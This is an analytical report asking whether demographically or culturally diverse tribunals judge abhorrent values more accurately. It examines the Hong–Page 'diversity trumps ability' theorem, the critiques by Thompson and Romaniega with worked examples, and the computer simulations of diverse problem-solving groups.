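# Are Diverse Groups Better Judges of Values? The Hong–Page Theorem, Its Critics and the Evidence

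## The claim and the steps it needs

The claim that diverse groups judge better than uniform ones belongs to social science and political philosophy, and people have applied it to research teams, juries and parliaments. Its best-known formal support is a theorem about teams of problem solvers, which Lu Hong and Scott Page published in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). The political theorist Hélène Landemore later built an argument for democracy on the theorem. It is less clear whether the claim also holds for moral judgement. For example, would a mixed membership improve the judgement of a body that decides which values are too abhorrent to receive a share of resources or influence? This report calls such a body a value tribunal.

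The question arises in writing about the world after transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Several authors propose that people with rival values should then divide resources instead of fighting over them. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* considers a possible bargain between deep ecologists and animal welfarists. *Stratified Utopia* describes a universe divided into shells around the Earth, with different shells for different values. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), imagine people of common-sense ethics taking the Milky Way while total utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of wellbeing, take every other reachable galaxy. Any such scheme needs a rule for which values should get nothing, and the fear is that whoever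 controls the AI will write that rule alone. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill writes that the first project to build superintelligence has to decide whom or what the system obeys. He says the obvious choice is the project's own governing board, which may then be able to decide what happens next for everyone. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he adds that a dominant power could train an AI to enforce a constitution, keep copies of it in several places and check later systems against the original, so that the constitution might hold indefinitely.

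The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib doubt this in *Liberalism Forever* (2026). They argue that no institution in history has had the dominance that permanent lock-in requires, and they see no obvious path to it from within liberal democracies. If they are right, the exclusions will come from ordinary legislatures and courts, and the question about membership applies to those bodies.

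### Four kinds of diversity

Members of a tribunal can differ in several ways, and failing to distinguish them causes much confusion. A community might, for example, petition for resources to punish its enemies without end.

Cognitive diversity is difference in how people represent a problem and search for answers. One member may compare the petition with past practices such as judicial torture, while another starts from a general principle about punishment and looks for exceptions. Demographic diversity is difference in sex, race, age, nationality and other group memberships. A woman of seventy and a man of twenty-five differ demographically even if they grew up on the same street and in the same congregation. Cultural diversity is difference in the traditions, religions and societies that formed the members. For example, one member may have been raised a Sikh in Punjab and another in a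 secular home in Denmark. Value diversity is difference in what members count as a good outcome, rather than how to reach it. Two members may agree on every fact about the petition and still disagree about it because one thinks the suffering of the wicked is good in itself and the other thinks no suffering is.

Steel, Fazelpour and colleagues (2018) point out in *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* that Hong and Page's model deals with differences in how solvers see and search a problem, and that Hong and Page distinguished these from what they called identity diversity, such as race and gender. Two sisters may reason differently, while seven judges from seven countries may all reason the same way because they trained at one law school.

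Even after someone has picked the attribute, there is more than one way to measure diversity. Steel and colleagues illustrate this by asking whether the crowd at a 2017 Sikh festival in Vancouver was religiously diverse. If diversity means an even spread over the religions, the crowd was not diverse. If it means matching a reference population, and that population is North American Sikhs, the crowd was diverse because their main sects were all present in proportion. The crowd was also diverse in the sense they call "normic", which means departing from whatever group is the norm, because most Canadians at the festival were not Christians. A tribunal could likewise give every religion equal seats, allocate seats in proportion to believers, or weight its membership towards people outside the dominant religion. These methods would produce tribunals with very different members, all of which could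 be described as diverse.

The counting rules go with different explanations of why diversity should help. An even spread widens the group's range of ideas. The normic sense fits standpoint theory, which holds that people disadvantaged by an unjust arrangement are more likely to come to see how it works, but only after critical work together. The philosopher Sandra Harding, a proponent of the theory, rejects what she calls "mere diversity" because it would mean making room for white supremacists. Her objection is especially strong when a group is judging values, because full value diversity would mean including the people whose values are being judged.

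### Two ways to be wrong

Wrongful exclusion is ruling a tolerable value abhorrent. Wrongful admission is letting an abhorrent value through.

One value that might be wrongly admitted is support for eternal punishment. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* includes a survey of 1,084 people in which 11 to 14 per cent of respondents in the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan agreed that if hell did not exist, we should create it to punish evil people with extreme suffering for ever. These respondents also chose "forever" as the right length for unbearable pain, and thought that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserved it. Admitting such a value could do harm far out of proportion to the share of resources it received. Many moral views give bads more weight than goods, and Forethought observes that on these views, spending even a small fraction of resources on carrying out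 threats could cancel most of the value of the future. The same would apply to resources spent on eternal punishment.

Wrongful exclusion is harder for a tribunal to notice, because its members find the excluded value repellent. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that a majority could ban things that it cares little about but a minority prizes. They also think that if there is an objectively correct morality, it would probably strike most people as very weird, even alien. If so, the tribunal's strong shared revulsion at a value is weaker evidence against that value than it feels. The revulsion could also become permanent, and the tribunal could then never correct its mistake. MacAskill suggests in *Persistent Path-Dependence* that people who can edit their own minds may come under social pressure to adopt "unshakeable abhorrence" towards views that their community finds unpalatable.

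The two errors trade off against each other. A tribunal that excludes nothing makes no wrongful exclusions, but it admits every abhorrent value. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 values come up for ruling and 10 of them are abhorrent. Tribunal A excludes 8 of the 10 abhorrent values and 9 of the 90 tolerable ones. Tribunal B excludes 5 of the 10 and 2 of the 90. A makes 2 wrongful admissions and 9 wrongful exclusions, for a total of 11 errors, while B makes 5 and 2, for a total of 7. If a wrongful admission is *w* times as bad as a wrongful exclusion, A still does less damage than B when 2*w* + 9 < 5*w* + 2, which means when *w* is above 7/3.

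People who differ a good deal may find it harder to agree on excluding anything. If exclusion needs a large majority, a more diverse tribunal could therefore be more lenient without being more discerning. An observer who counted only wrongful exclusions would mistake this leniency for better judgement.

How much harm either error does depends on whether anyone can undo it. In *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions should lapse unless renewed, and cites Thomas Jefferson's view that every constitution naturally expires after 19 years. Expiry would help those wrongly excluded, but would help less against a wrongly admitted group that had already used its share.

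### Accuracy, fairness and acceptance

People want mixed tribunals for at least three reasons. A mixed tribunal may judge more accurately, making fewer or less serious errors when both kinds of error are counted. It may be fairer, because people who must live under a ruling have some claim to help make it. The losers may also accept its rulings more readily, which matters a great deal if the alternative is war.

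These can come apart. A tribunal with one seat for every major faith might satisfy all the faiths and still wrongly exclude a value that none of them holds. Forethought draws the line in general terms: a procedure designed to give everyone what they want can produce very different results from the procedure that best pools everyone's guesses about what is right. Goldstein and Salib keep the two apart as well. They cite Hong and Page, along with Landemore, for the argument that democracy is accurate, and treat compromise among groups with different moral values as a separate argument. They expect the first to weaken in the far future, as technology makes individual predictions very accurate, and think the second could matter more. (Better prediction would not by itself tell anyone what is abhorrent, so their doubt about the first argument may not carry over to a value tribunal.)

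Different reasons for diversity also support different memberships. Steel and colleagues consider democratic legitimacy an obvious reason for a group to match the general population. Accuracy is sometimes a reason to match a population too, but perhaps a different one. For example, a fair picture of expert opinion on climate change reflects the spread of views among climate scientists, which differs from the spread among the public. It is far from obvious who the relevant experts on abhorrent values would be.

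From here on the subject is accuracy alone. A negative answer would leave the cases from fairness and acceptance where they stand.

### Six steps from the theorem to a tribunal

To get from Hong and Page's result to the conclusion that a demographically or culturally mixed tribunal judges better, one needs all of the following.

1. Diverse groups beat groups of the ablest. "Ability" here has a narrow meaning, a solver's average score when working alone on one problem. The evidence is mathematical proof and computer simulation. A proof establishes what follows from its assumptions, and simulations can test how far the result survives when the assumptions change. Neither involves any people.

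2. The advantage holds for yes-or-no rulings. Hong and Page's solvers take turns improving on one another's answers until nobody can find a better one. A tribunal that can only admit or exclude has no such series of improvements to make. The relevant evidence is a different body of mathematics, on voting, which goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785 and starts from voters who are each more likely than chance to be right. A central issue there is correlated error, the tendency of members to be wrong about the same things, so that adding members corrects little.

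3. Members share a standard, or at least recognise a better answer when someone shows it to them. Models whose members score answers differently bear on this, and so does philosophy. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that if there are no objective moral facts, people who reflect carefully from different starting points have little reason to end up with the same view of the best future. A tribunal needs less than that. It needs agreement about the worst values, which may be easier to get, though that too requires evidence.

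4. A demographic or cultural mix supplies the relevant differences in thinking. Surveys that compare moral judgements across sexes, ages, nations and religions are the natural test. It is not enough for groups to differ on average about something; they have to differ on the sort of question the tribunal hears, and by enough that a handful of members would be likely to show it. Some perspectives may also be out of reach of any human mix. Forethought notes that humans slaughter some 200 million chickens a day, and that chickens cannot organise or speak up. Nor would digital minds complain if their designers had made them never to do so.

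5. Real groups realise the gain. People defer to the chair, keep quiet or talk past one another, and a useful thought that nobody voices does no good. Here the evidence comes from experiments on teams, from meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many others) and from the records of juries and courts. It takes care to read. If mixed teams run into trouble mainly where white men are the large majority, the cause might be the lack of balance as such, or it might be the dominance of a privileged group, and Steel and colleagues warn that comparisons of this kind often cannot tell the two apart.

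6. The gain extends to moral questions. Most team experiments use tasks with a checkable answer, and a ruling on abhorrence has no answer key. Researchers can put moral dilemmas to groups and see how discussion changes the verdicts, or look to history for outsiders who saw a wrong that local people had missed. The historical route has a trap in it. Present-day values are the product of that same history, so it is no surprise, as Moorhouse and MacAskill remark, that the past seems to have moved towards them.

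This argument needs all six steps to be true, so their probabilities multiply. Someone who gave each step an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones were, would give the whole argument 0.8⁶, or about a one in four chance. If a step failed, other evidence could still support the conclusion. For example, if experiments showed directly that mixed panels make fewer errors on moral questions, the case for a mixed tribunal would not need the theorem, and the first three steps could all be false without weakening it.

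## The Hong–Page theorem and Thompson's critique

The first of the six steps is the claim that diverse groups outperform groups of the most able people, and those who accept it usually cite the Hong–Page theorem as proof. The theorem concerns an abstract search for the best answer to a problem. In one example from *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, the problem is to design a petrol engine, the possible answers are designs, and each design's score is its efficiency.

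### The model

The theorem assumes a finite set X of possible answers. A value function V gives each answer x a score V(x) between 0 and 1, and exactly one answer, x\*, has the top score of 1. All solvers use the same V, which is a large assumption for a moral problem.

A solver is a function φ from X to X. If the search starts at x, the solver's heuristic leads to some answer φ(x) and stops there. Hong and Page build two conditions into this definition:

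- V(φ(x)) ≥ V(x) for every x. A solver never makes an answer worse.
- φ(φ(x)) = φ(x) for every x. A second try from the stopping point gains nothing.

A solver's ability is its average score when working alone. This is the sum of V(φ(x))ν(x) over every x in X, where ν(x) is the probability that the search starts at x. Every answer has some chance of being the starting point, and in the examples below the chances are equal.

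Solvers can also work in groups. Hong and Page don't specify how, except that a group can stop only at an answer where every member is stuck. The simplest arrangement is a relay, in which each solver starts where the last one got stuck.

The theorem then needs three assumptions about the population of solvers, written Φ.

1. Difficulty: every solver fails from some starting point. For every φ in Φ there is an x with φ(x) ≠ x\*.
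2. Diversity: from every answer but the best, some solver moves. For every x ≠ x\* there is a φ in Φ with φ(x) ≠ x.
3. Uniqueness: one solver in Φ has higher ability than all the others.

The name of the second assumption slightly overstates it. The assumption requires only that, for every answer short of the best, at least one solver can find a better one. It does not measure how much the solvers differ, and a population of two can satisfy it.

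### Four answers and three solvers

In *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, Álvaro Romaniega (2023) gives an example small enough to work by hand, with four answers, a to d, and three solvers. The table shows which answer each solver reaches from each starting point.

| Start | Score V | φ₁ | φ₂ | φ₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/4 | b | a | b |
| b | 1/2 | b | c | b |
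| c | 3/4 | d | c | c |
| d | 1 | d | d | d |

Starting from a, b, c and d in turn, solver φ₁ ends at b, b, d and d, so its ability is (1/2 + 1/2 + 1 + 1)/4 = 3/4. Solver φ₂ ends at a, c, c and d, so its ability is (1/4 + 3/4 + 3/4 + 1)/4 = 11/16. Solver φ₃ ends at b, b, c and d, and its ability is also 11/16.

The assumptions all hold. Every solver fails when it starts from a. φ₁ and φ₃ move from a, φ₂ moves from b, and φ₁ moves from c. Only φ₁ has an ability of 3/4.

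When all three work in relay from a, φ₁ moves to b and gets stuck, φ₂ moves from b to c and gets stuck, and φ₁ moves from c to d. The group reaches d from the other starting points too, so it scores 1 on average, while φ₁ alone scores 3/4. Any number of copies of φ₁ would also score 3/4, because each copy gets stuck at b.

The pairs are more interesting than the full group.

| Group | Ends at, from a, b, c, d | Average score |
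|---|---|---|
| φ₁ and φ₂ | d, d, d, d | 1 |
| φ₁ and φ₃ | b, b, d, d | 3/4 |
| φ₂ and φ₃ | c, c, c, d | 13/16 |

Solvers φ₂ and φ₃ have equal ability, but φ₁ and φ₂ together score perfectly, while φ₁ and φ₃ together do no better than φ₁ alone, because φ₃ never moves from an answer where φ₁ is stuck. In the last row, the two weaker solvers, φ₂ and φ₃, together score 13/16, more than the 3/4 that the best solver, φ₁, scores alone. Romaniega writes that a group without φ₁ cannot outperform it in this example, which is a slip if performance means average score, as it does in the theorem. He may have had in mind that φ₂ and φ₃ never get from c to d, which φ₁ does.

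### The theorem and its proof

Hong and Page form groups by drawing solvers at random from Φ. Each solver can be drawn any number of times, as if there were unlimited copies of it. Hong and Page conclude that, with probability one, there are whole numbers N₁ and N, with N larger than N₁, such that N₁ solvers drawn at random outperform the best N₁ solvers from a separate draw of N.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson explains the proof with a die. Each face stands for one of six distinct solvers, and Solver 1 is the most able.

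If we throw the die fifty times and put the solvers that come up into Group A, the chance that a particular face never appears is (5/6)⁵⁰, or about 1 in 9,100. The chance that at least one of the six is missing is at most six times as large, or about 1 in 1,500. So Group A almost certainly contains every solver, most of them several times over.

Suppose we then throw the die 10,000 times and keep the best fifty solvers that come up as Group B. Solver 1 should appear about 1,667 times, so Group B will almost certainly consist of fifty copies of Solver 1.

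Group A always finds x\*. At any other answer, some solver moves, by assumption 2, and the move is an improvement as long as no two answers have the same score. There are only finitely many answers, so the improvements must end, and they can end only at x\*. Group B's fifty copies get stuck exactly where a single copy does, and by assumption 1 a single copy fails from some starting point, so Group B does not always find x\*. Group A therefore scores 1 and Group B scores less than 1.

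Fifty throws make success very likely, but Hong and Page need it to be certain. Let m be the probability of drawing the least likely solver, which is 1/6 for the die. At any answer other than x\*, at least one solver in Φ moves, so a random draw is stuck there with probability at most 1 − m, and all n draws are stuck there with probability at most (1 − m)ⁿ. If there are |X| answers in total, the chance that the group can get stuck anywhere short of x\* is at most (|X| − 1)(1 − m)ⁿ. This bound shrinks so fast as n grows that, with probability one, the random group eventually has no dead ends. By the law of large numbers, a large enough second draw also contains any desired number of copies of the best solver.

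In the theorem, the group size N₁ may depend on how the random draws turn out, so one can keep adding solvers until the group is good enough. The theorem does not guarantee that a random group of a size fixed in advance will win. In the four-answer example, with each solver equally likely to be drawn, two random draws beat two copies of φ₁ only four times in nine, because the pair must contain φ₂ and a different solver. Ten random draws beat ten copies of φ₁ about 98% of the time.

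### Ties

Thompson's first objection is that the theorem as printed is false. Hong and Page explain assumption 2 by saying that when one solver gets stuck, another can find an improvement. The formula only requires the other solver to move, and a move between two answers of equal value improves nothing. Thompson's counterexample uses this gap. (The scores run from 1 to 3 instead of 0 to 1, which makes no difference.)

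| Start | Score V | φ₁ | φ₂ | φ₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | d | c | b |
| b | 2 | b | c | b |
| c | 2 | c | c | b |
| d | 3 | d | d | d |

The abilities are 5/2, 9/4 and 9/4, so φ₁ is the unique best solver, and the other assumptions hold as well. But the only possible move from b is to c, and the only possible move from c is back to b, so nobody ever gets from either to d. No group can do better than φ₁ alone, so no N₁ and N satisfy the theorem's conclusion. Thompson repairs the theorem by adding the assumption that V is one-to-one, meaning that no two answers have the same score. Every move is then an improvement, and the proof works.

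Page replied twice. One reply was a 2015 letter to the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*, "Diversity Trumps Ability and the Proper Use of Mathematics". In the passage that Romaniega quotes, Page calls the counterexample erroneous because it violates Condition 3 in his book *The Difference*, which he says requires that some solvers can improve on any answer short of the best. Romaniega objects that the book words Condition 3 differently. It requires only that no answer short of the best be a "local optimum" for all solvers, and under the formal definition of 2004, a solver's local optima are the answers where it stops. The counterexample satisfies the condition under that definition.

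Page has a better case than this suggests, because he and Hong evidently meant a stronger condition all along and wrote down a formula that was too weak. In *Making the Difference*, an article adapted from the book, Page (2007) states Condition 3 in the disputed words but then explains that some solver must be able to find an improvement, however small. The informal summary in the 2004 paper has the same requirement. So Thompson is right about the printed theorem, but the error is easy to fix.

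Page concedes most of this in his other reply, which appears at the end of *Mathematicians refute oft-cited ‘diversity trumps ability’ study*, an article in The College Fix, a news site about American universities. He writes that he and Hong had neglected to include their assumption that no two answers have exactly the same value. He adds that ties have zero probability if the scores are random, and that social scientists by convention leave such cases out. Leaving them out is fair for a continuous quantity such as fuel efficiency, but less so when people score on a coarse scale. A panel that marks a hundred proposals out of ten, for example, has to give many of them the same mark. Romaniega similarly points out that if nobody can tell which of two answers is better, it is sensible in practice to treat them as equal.

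Daniel Kuehn offered a different defence in a 2017 note in *Critical Review*. He argued that adding a tie-breaking rule to the theorem would deal with the problem, since shoppers who are indifferent between one more apple and one more orange still buy something, and a meeting can still choose between two equally good options. Romaniega answers that the group in the counterexample can easily choose between b and c, but a tie-breaking rule will never select d because nobody can get there from either option.

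Romaniega is right about that group, but Kuehn's rule does save the theorem if it ranks the tied answers. Suppose the rule puts c above b. Then φ₃, which moves from c to b, makes an answer worse, which the definition of a solver forbids. Ranking b above c disqualifies φ₂ in the same way. Either way, the counterexample no longer meets the theorem's conditions, so it doesn't refute the theorem. But this is the same as Thompson's repair, and it saves the theorem by excluding the group, which still gets stuck.

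Ties between solvers cause a separate problem. Hong and Page state that if V is one-to-one and all starting points are equally likely, the best solver is automatically unique. Romaniega shows that this is false. Suppose a, b, c and d score 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 1. One solver stays put at a and b but goes from c to d. Another goes from a and b to c, and stays put at c. Both stay at d, and both average 0.625. Together they always reach d, so no random group can beat this ablest group. Exact ties are rare, but any real measurement of ability has a margin of error, so several people may be indistinguishable at the top.

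### Copies of one solver count as one

The proof requires that fifty copies of the best solver do no better than one. This follows from the definition of a solver and the fact that solvers work in relay, since a copy that takes over where another got stuck is stuck too. Thompson calls the condition "strikingly restrictive and artificial" because it rules out any intelligent division of work. She writes that ten copies of one algorithm set to paint a house will paint the same wall ten times, while ten people probably will not.

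Romaniega asks whether someone facing a very hard mathematical problem, such as the Navier–Stokes problem, should conjure up one Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, or a hundred working together. In the model, the other ninety-nine would add nothing. He suggests two alternative assumptions that seem at least as natural as the model's. A solver might improve on its own answer given more time, so that V(φ(φ(x))) is sometimes greater than V(φ(x)). Or copies might divide the work and combine their findings. On either assumption, a large group of copies might also find x\*, and the theorem would no longer guarantee that the random group wins.

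Hong and Page anticipated some of this criticism. They write that the best group's members are identical only because the model is finite, and that in a more general version the best solvers are similar but not identical. Romaniega replies that identical solvers also appear in the general version, and that the similarity of its best solvers is another assumption. An appendix to the working paper assumes that the best solvers lie close to the single best one, where "close" is defined so that they have nearly the same weaknesses.

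This objection seems to me the most important for anyone who wants to apply the theorem, because much of the theorem's popular appeal depends on the idea that top performers think alike.

Page argues that diverse groups do better because the best solvers probably have similar perspectives and heuristics, so they get stuck in the same places. That may well be true of some professions, but the theorem cannot support this claim about people, because its proof assumes that the best solvers are similar. Even seven judges from one law school differ from seven copies of a solver, since they can divide up the evidence and one may notice what another missed.

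### Group sizes and the twenty best

Hong and Page introduce their result with a hiring problem. An organisation tests 1,000 applicants, who score between 60% and 90%. It could hire the top scorer, the twenty people with the next-highest scores, or twenty people at random. Hong and Page say they provide conditions under which the random twenty are better than the high-scoring twenty.

Thompson objects that the theorem has no bearing on hiring, because an employer who wanted to use it would have to clone the applicants and hire from the clones. N₁ and N will generally be much larger than the number of distinct solvers, as in the die example, where fifty "solvers" come from a population of six.

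If a firm needed all 1,000 applicants to avoid dead ends, and each draw was equally likely to produce any of them, it would take about 7,500 draws on average to get everyone at least once. Filling a rival group of 7,500 with copies of the top scorer would take about 7.5 million draws. The random group does not always need everyone, since it only has to beat the best solver. But in an example with twelve solvers, Romaniega estimates that it still takes more draws than there are solvers, with an average of about 17 to get the best solver and one suitable partner, and about 36 to get all twelve.

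A smaller random group may also win, as φ₂ and φ₃ do in the four-answer example, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Since extra copies add nothing, the theorem in effect compares one imperfect solver with all the solvers, or with enough of them to have the advantage. The larger group will usually include that one solver. Romaniega says that Hong and Page should have added a fourth option to their hiring problem: a subset of the applicants large enough to outperform the top scorer. Nobody doubted that this option beats hiring the top scorer alone, which is what the theorem shows.

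Page has repeatedly described the comparison differently. In a talk at the European Central Bank, which Romaniega quotes, he compares the twenty best individuals with a random twenty, and says that the diverse group almost always wins if you do the maths with groups of ten or twenty. In *Making the Difference*, Page draws both teams from one large pool, such as everyone who works for a firm. He warns that the pool must not be too small, because the best ten from a pool of fifteen will inevitably be diverse and should beat a random ten. This is sensible advice, but it concerns a draw without copies, which the theorem does not cover. *Diverse groups find better solutions to problems, U-M researcher says*, an announcement from the University of Michigan, where Page works, credits both computational and mathematical models with the finding that random groups of 10, 20 and even 40 outperform the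 best. Only the computer simulations deal with groups of fixed size like these.

Without copies, either side can win. Take Romaniega's four answers and three solvers again and change only the score of b, which was 1/2.

| Score of b | Ability of φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ | Two ablest solvers | Their joint score | Average over all three pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.70, 0.69, 0.64 | φ₁ and φ₂ | 1 | 0.84 |
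| 0.6 | 0.80, 0.69, 0.74 | φ₁ and φ₃ | 0.80 | 0.87 |

When b scores 0.4, the two ablest solvers are perfect together and a random pair does worse on average. When b scores 0.6, φ₃ overtakes φ₂, so the ablest pair is now φ₁ and φ₃, but φ₃ adds nothing to φ₁. A random pair now does better on average than the ablest pair, and even the two least able solvers do slightly better, with 0.81. So the effect Hong and Page describe occurs in some cases and does not depend on cloning. But all three of their assumptions hold in both rows of the table, so an employer cannot use them to tell which row applies.

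### Whether the conclusion restates the premises

Thompson also argues that the theorem, once corrected, is trivial. On her reading, it assumes that one person working alone will sometimes fail at a task and that the whole group working together will always succeed, and it concludes only that the group does better than the one person. She describes it as little more than a restatement of its hypotheses.

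Romaniega supports this with a version that needs no copies and no probability. The solvers together always reach x\*, because at least one of them can improve on any other answer. The best solver is assumed not to always reach x\*, so the solvers together outperform the best solver. He argues that this version already contains all the theorem's content about ability and diversity, and that the random draws only serve to fill one group with every solver and the other with copies of the best, using a probability argument that would also work for coloured balls in a box.

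Every theorem follows from its premises, and a short proof is not a defect in itself, but triviality matters here because of what Page claimed for the result. *Making the Difference* compares it to the Pythagorean theorem, and *The Difference* describes the claim that diversity trumps ability as true in the way that 1 + 1 = 2 is true. But the proof doesn't make it any more certain that a committee, a firm or a tribunal satisfies the premises, and someone who doubted that diverse groups do better could doubt the premise that there is always a member who can improve on the current answer.

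The premises also imply more than Hong and Page claim. Romaniega points out that, under these premises, a large enough random group not only beats the best solver but always finds the best possible answer, which every member accepts. At least one of the assumptions therefore fails when a court splits five to four, or when a committee agrees on a mediocre plan after hearing from everyone in the population.

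In his reply on The College Fix, Page accepts that the conditions are "rather strong" and gives two reasons for proving extreme results anyway. First, they show whether something is possible at all. Second, outcomes often change gradually, so a set of cases in which the random group always wins probably lies within a much larger set in which it usually wins. The first reason is good, although a small example like the table above would serve just as well. The second is a conjecture, which Page supports with simulations of cases the theorem does not cover.

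He also defends the model as a way of thinking. It treats people as collections of tools, and ability as the fit between a person's tools and the problem. This part of Hong and Page's work survives Thompson's critique. The four-answer example supports their conclusion that a person's value to a group depends on who else is in it, since φ₂ and φ₃ have the same test score but only one of them can help φ₁. Someone choosing members for a value tribunal might reasonably ask what each candidate would notice that the others would miss. Picking members at random is only one way to cover those particular blind spots.

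Romaniega prefers to say that the theorem requires a more able solver wherever others fall short, not diversity. This is partly a matter of wording. Solver φ₂ is better than φ₁ at one answer but has lower ability overall, so its contribution can be described as either local skill or diversity. His stronger point is that the theorem assumes a good deal of competence, because no solver may ever make an answer worse, from any starting point. Page puts the requirement informally as "all problem solvers are smart", and formalises it by requiring that the places where each solver gets stuck can be listed. Romaniega observes that a solver which always jumps to the worst possible answer would pass this test, because its list would contain only that answer.

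### A theorem in which ability wins

Romaniega proves a theorem with the opposite conclusion to show how much depends on the assumptions. He drops the copies and lets members disagree. Members speak in random order, and everyone has some chance of speaking. If one member moves the group from x to y and another immediately moves it back, the discussion ends with x as the group's answer.

He compares two groups. In the ability group, no member ever makes an answer worse. From some answers, all the members go directly to x\*, which makes them alike. From each of the other answers, exactly one member moves. The diversity group has a wider range, since its members can between them reach every better answer from almost every starting answer. But one member moves from a particular answer, x₀, to a worse one.

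The ability group always reaches x\*, because some member can improve on any other answer and no member ever makes an answer worse. In the diversity group, there is some chance that the flawed member speaks when the group is at x₀ and moves it to a worse answer, and that the next speaker moves it back to x₀. The discussion then ends short of x\*. This possibility brings the diversity group's average below 1, so the ability group does better.

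Ability may trump diversity by very little. Suppose four answers, a, b, c and d, score 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1, and a diversity group has 120 members, each equally likely to speak next. At c, the flawed member moves to b and the other 119 move to d. At b, half the members move to c and half to d. At a, the members divide equally between b, c and d. If the flawed member is one of those who go straight to d from a and b, the diversity group averages about 0.999, and ability wins by about 0.001.

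The result also depends on the rule that a single reversal ends the discussion. If the members kept talking, the diversity group would reach x\* with probability one, because there is always some route to x\* and nobody leaves it. Real meetings sometimes break down over one disagreement, but they often continue. The ability group still has to satisfy a version of Hong and Page's diversity assumption. If some answer short of x\* left all its members stuck, it too would sometimes fail.

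Romaniega considers his assumptions more plausible than the originals because they need no clones and leave room for disagreement. He is right on both points, but his assumptions are hardly less tailored to the result. Each theorem gives a flaw only to the group that loses. Hong and Page give the ablest group a blind spot, and Romaniega gives the diverse group a member who does harm. He says that his theorem has no social content and is meant to show how the result depends on the choice of assumptions.

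Page's position is fairly close to this. In his reply on The College Fix, titled "Ability Can Trump Diversity (It also may not)", he writes that one can construct any number of sufficient conditions for either outcome. He says that he and Hong were surprised by how often the diverse groups won. He is referring to the range of cases that the model allows, most of which no theorem covers.

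## Computer simulations of diverse and high-scoring groups

The claim that diverse groups often outperform high-scoring ones, and not only in hand-picked examples, rests on computer simulations. Hong and Page ran the first simulation for *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) treat that simulation as the main evidence that diversity trumps ability, and the theorem as a partial explanation of it.

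### The 2004 simulation

The possible answers are 2,000 points on a ring, so ten points on from point 1,995 is point 5. The computer gives each point a random score of up to 100, independent of its neighbours' scores. A solver is an ordered list of three different step sizes between 1 and 20, which gives 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 possible solvers. Each solver cycles through its steps in order, always going forward round the ring. It takes a step only if the new point has a higher score, and stops when all three steps fail in a row.

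Here is the solver (4, 12, 7) starting from point 1,985, with invented scores.

| Standing on (score) | Step tried | Point tested (score) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,985 (40) | 4 | 1,989 (35) | stays |
| 1,985 (40) | 12 | 1,997 (62) | moves |
| 1,997 (62) | 7 | 4 (81) | moves |
| 4 (81) | 4 | 8 (77) | stays |
| 4 (81) | 12 | 16 (50) | stays |
| 4 (81) | 7 | 11 (12) | stays, and stops |

The solver's result from this starting point is 81. The computer ranks all the solvers by ability on one landscape, using all 2,000 starting points. It puts the ten best in one group and draws ten at random for the other.

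Each group then works in relay until every member is stuck. If solver (9, 2, 15) follows (4, 12, 7), it takes over at point 4 and first tests point 13. The group's score is again the average over all starting points.

Random groups usually score higher than groups of the best solvers. Grim and colleagues repeated the experiment with step sizes from 1 to 12, which gives 1,320 solvers, and with groups of nine. Over 1,000 random landscapes, the random groups averaged 94.82 and the groups of the best averaged 92.53. The random group scored higher in 97.6% of the runs. The difference of about two points is almost a third of the gap between the best solvers' average and 100.

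Thompson points out, as do Grim and colleagues, that the theorem does not cover this experiment. The theorem requires that, for every answer except the best, at least one solver can improve on it. On the ring, about one point in 21, or roughly 95 of the 2,000, outscores the next 20 points and so traps every solver. Thompson adds that a program that checked all 2,000 points would beat both groups. She is right, but the ring stands in for problems with far too many answers to check.

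### Randomness or coverage

Thompson reproduced the random groups' win, but she thinks randomness explains it, not diversity. Computer scientists have known for decades that random choices can improve an algorithm, and some standard tests for prime numbers depend on them. If diversity were the cause, she argues, the most diverse groups should do best. She built several groups of ten with the highest possible diversity by Hong and Page's measure, and every one scored below the median of 200 random groups.

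Grim and colleagues found the opposite. Their most diverse groups clearly outperformed random ones.

Both findings can be true, because the two sides measure diversity differently. Hong and Page compare solvers position by position. The lists (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) differ in all three positions, so they count as maximally diverse even though they contain the same steps. Grim and colleagues measure coverage, the number of different step sizes the members have between them. Coverage matters more in a relay, because a group stops only where none of its steps leads to a higher point. The order of the steps doesn't change which points those are, so (3, 1, 2) gets stuck wherever (1, 2, 3) does.

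A group of ten with the maximum diversity by position can cover all twenty step sizes or only ten. For example, the lists (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 4) and so on up to (10, 1, 2) cover only ten.

Thompson printed the members of two of her groups, so one can compare the measures directly. Measured by position, the ten best solvers are only slightly less diverse than the ten random ones, with 120 against 131 out of a possible 135. But the random solvers use 19 of the 20 step sizes, and the ten best use only 10. On a random landscape, a point that traps a group with *m* step sizes must score higher than *m* other points. The average score of such points is 100(*m* + 1)/(*m* + 2), or about 91.7 for ten step sizes and 95.2 for nineteen.

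Daniel Singer, one of Grim's co-authors, answered Thompson in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019). According to Grim and colleagues, he argued that newer complexity research undermines her appeal to randomness, and that diverse groups are indisputably stronger than random ones on some measures of diversity. Hankins, Muldoon and Schaefer built on Singer's version of the model in *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* (2023) and report that coverage appears to explain most of the benefit, while order explains little of it.

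This seems a good answer to Thompson in the case of the ring. Drawing members at random is an easy way to get coverage, but drawing them to avoid repeats is better. Randomness can still help in other models. In *Better than best*, Wu (2024) simulated groups whose members see one another's answers, and found that members who switch to a randomly chosen better answer can outperform members who always switch to the best one. That randomness is in how members search, though, rather than in how they are selected.

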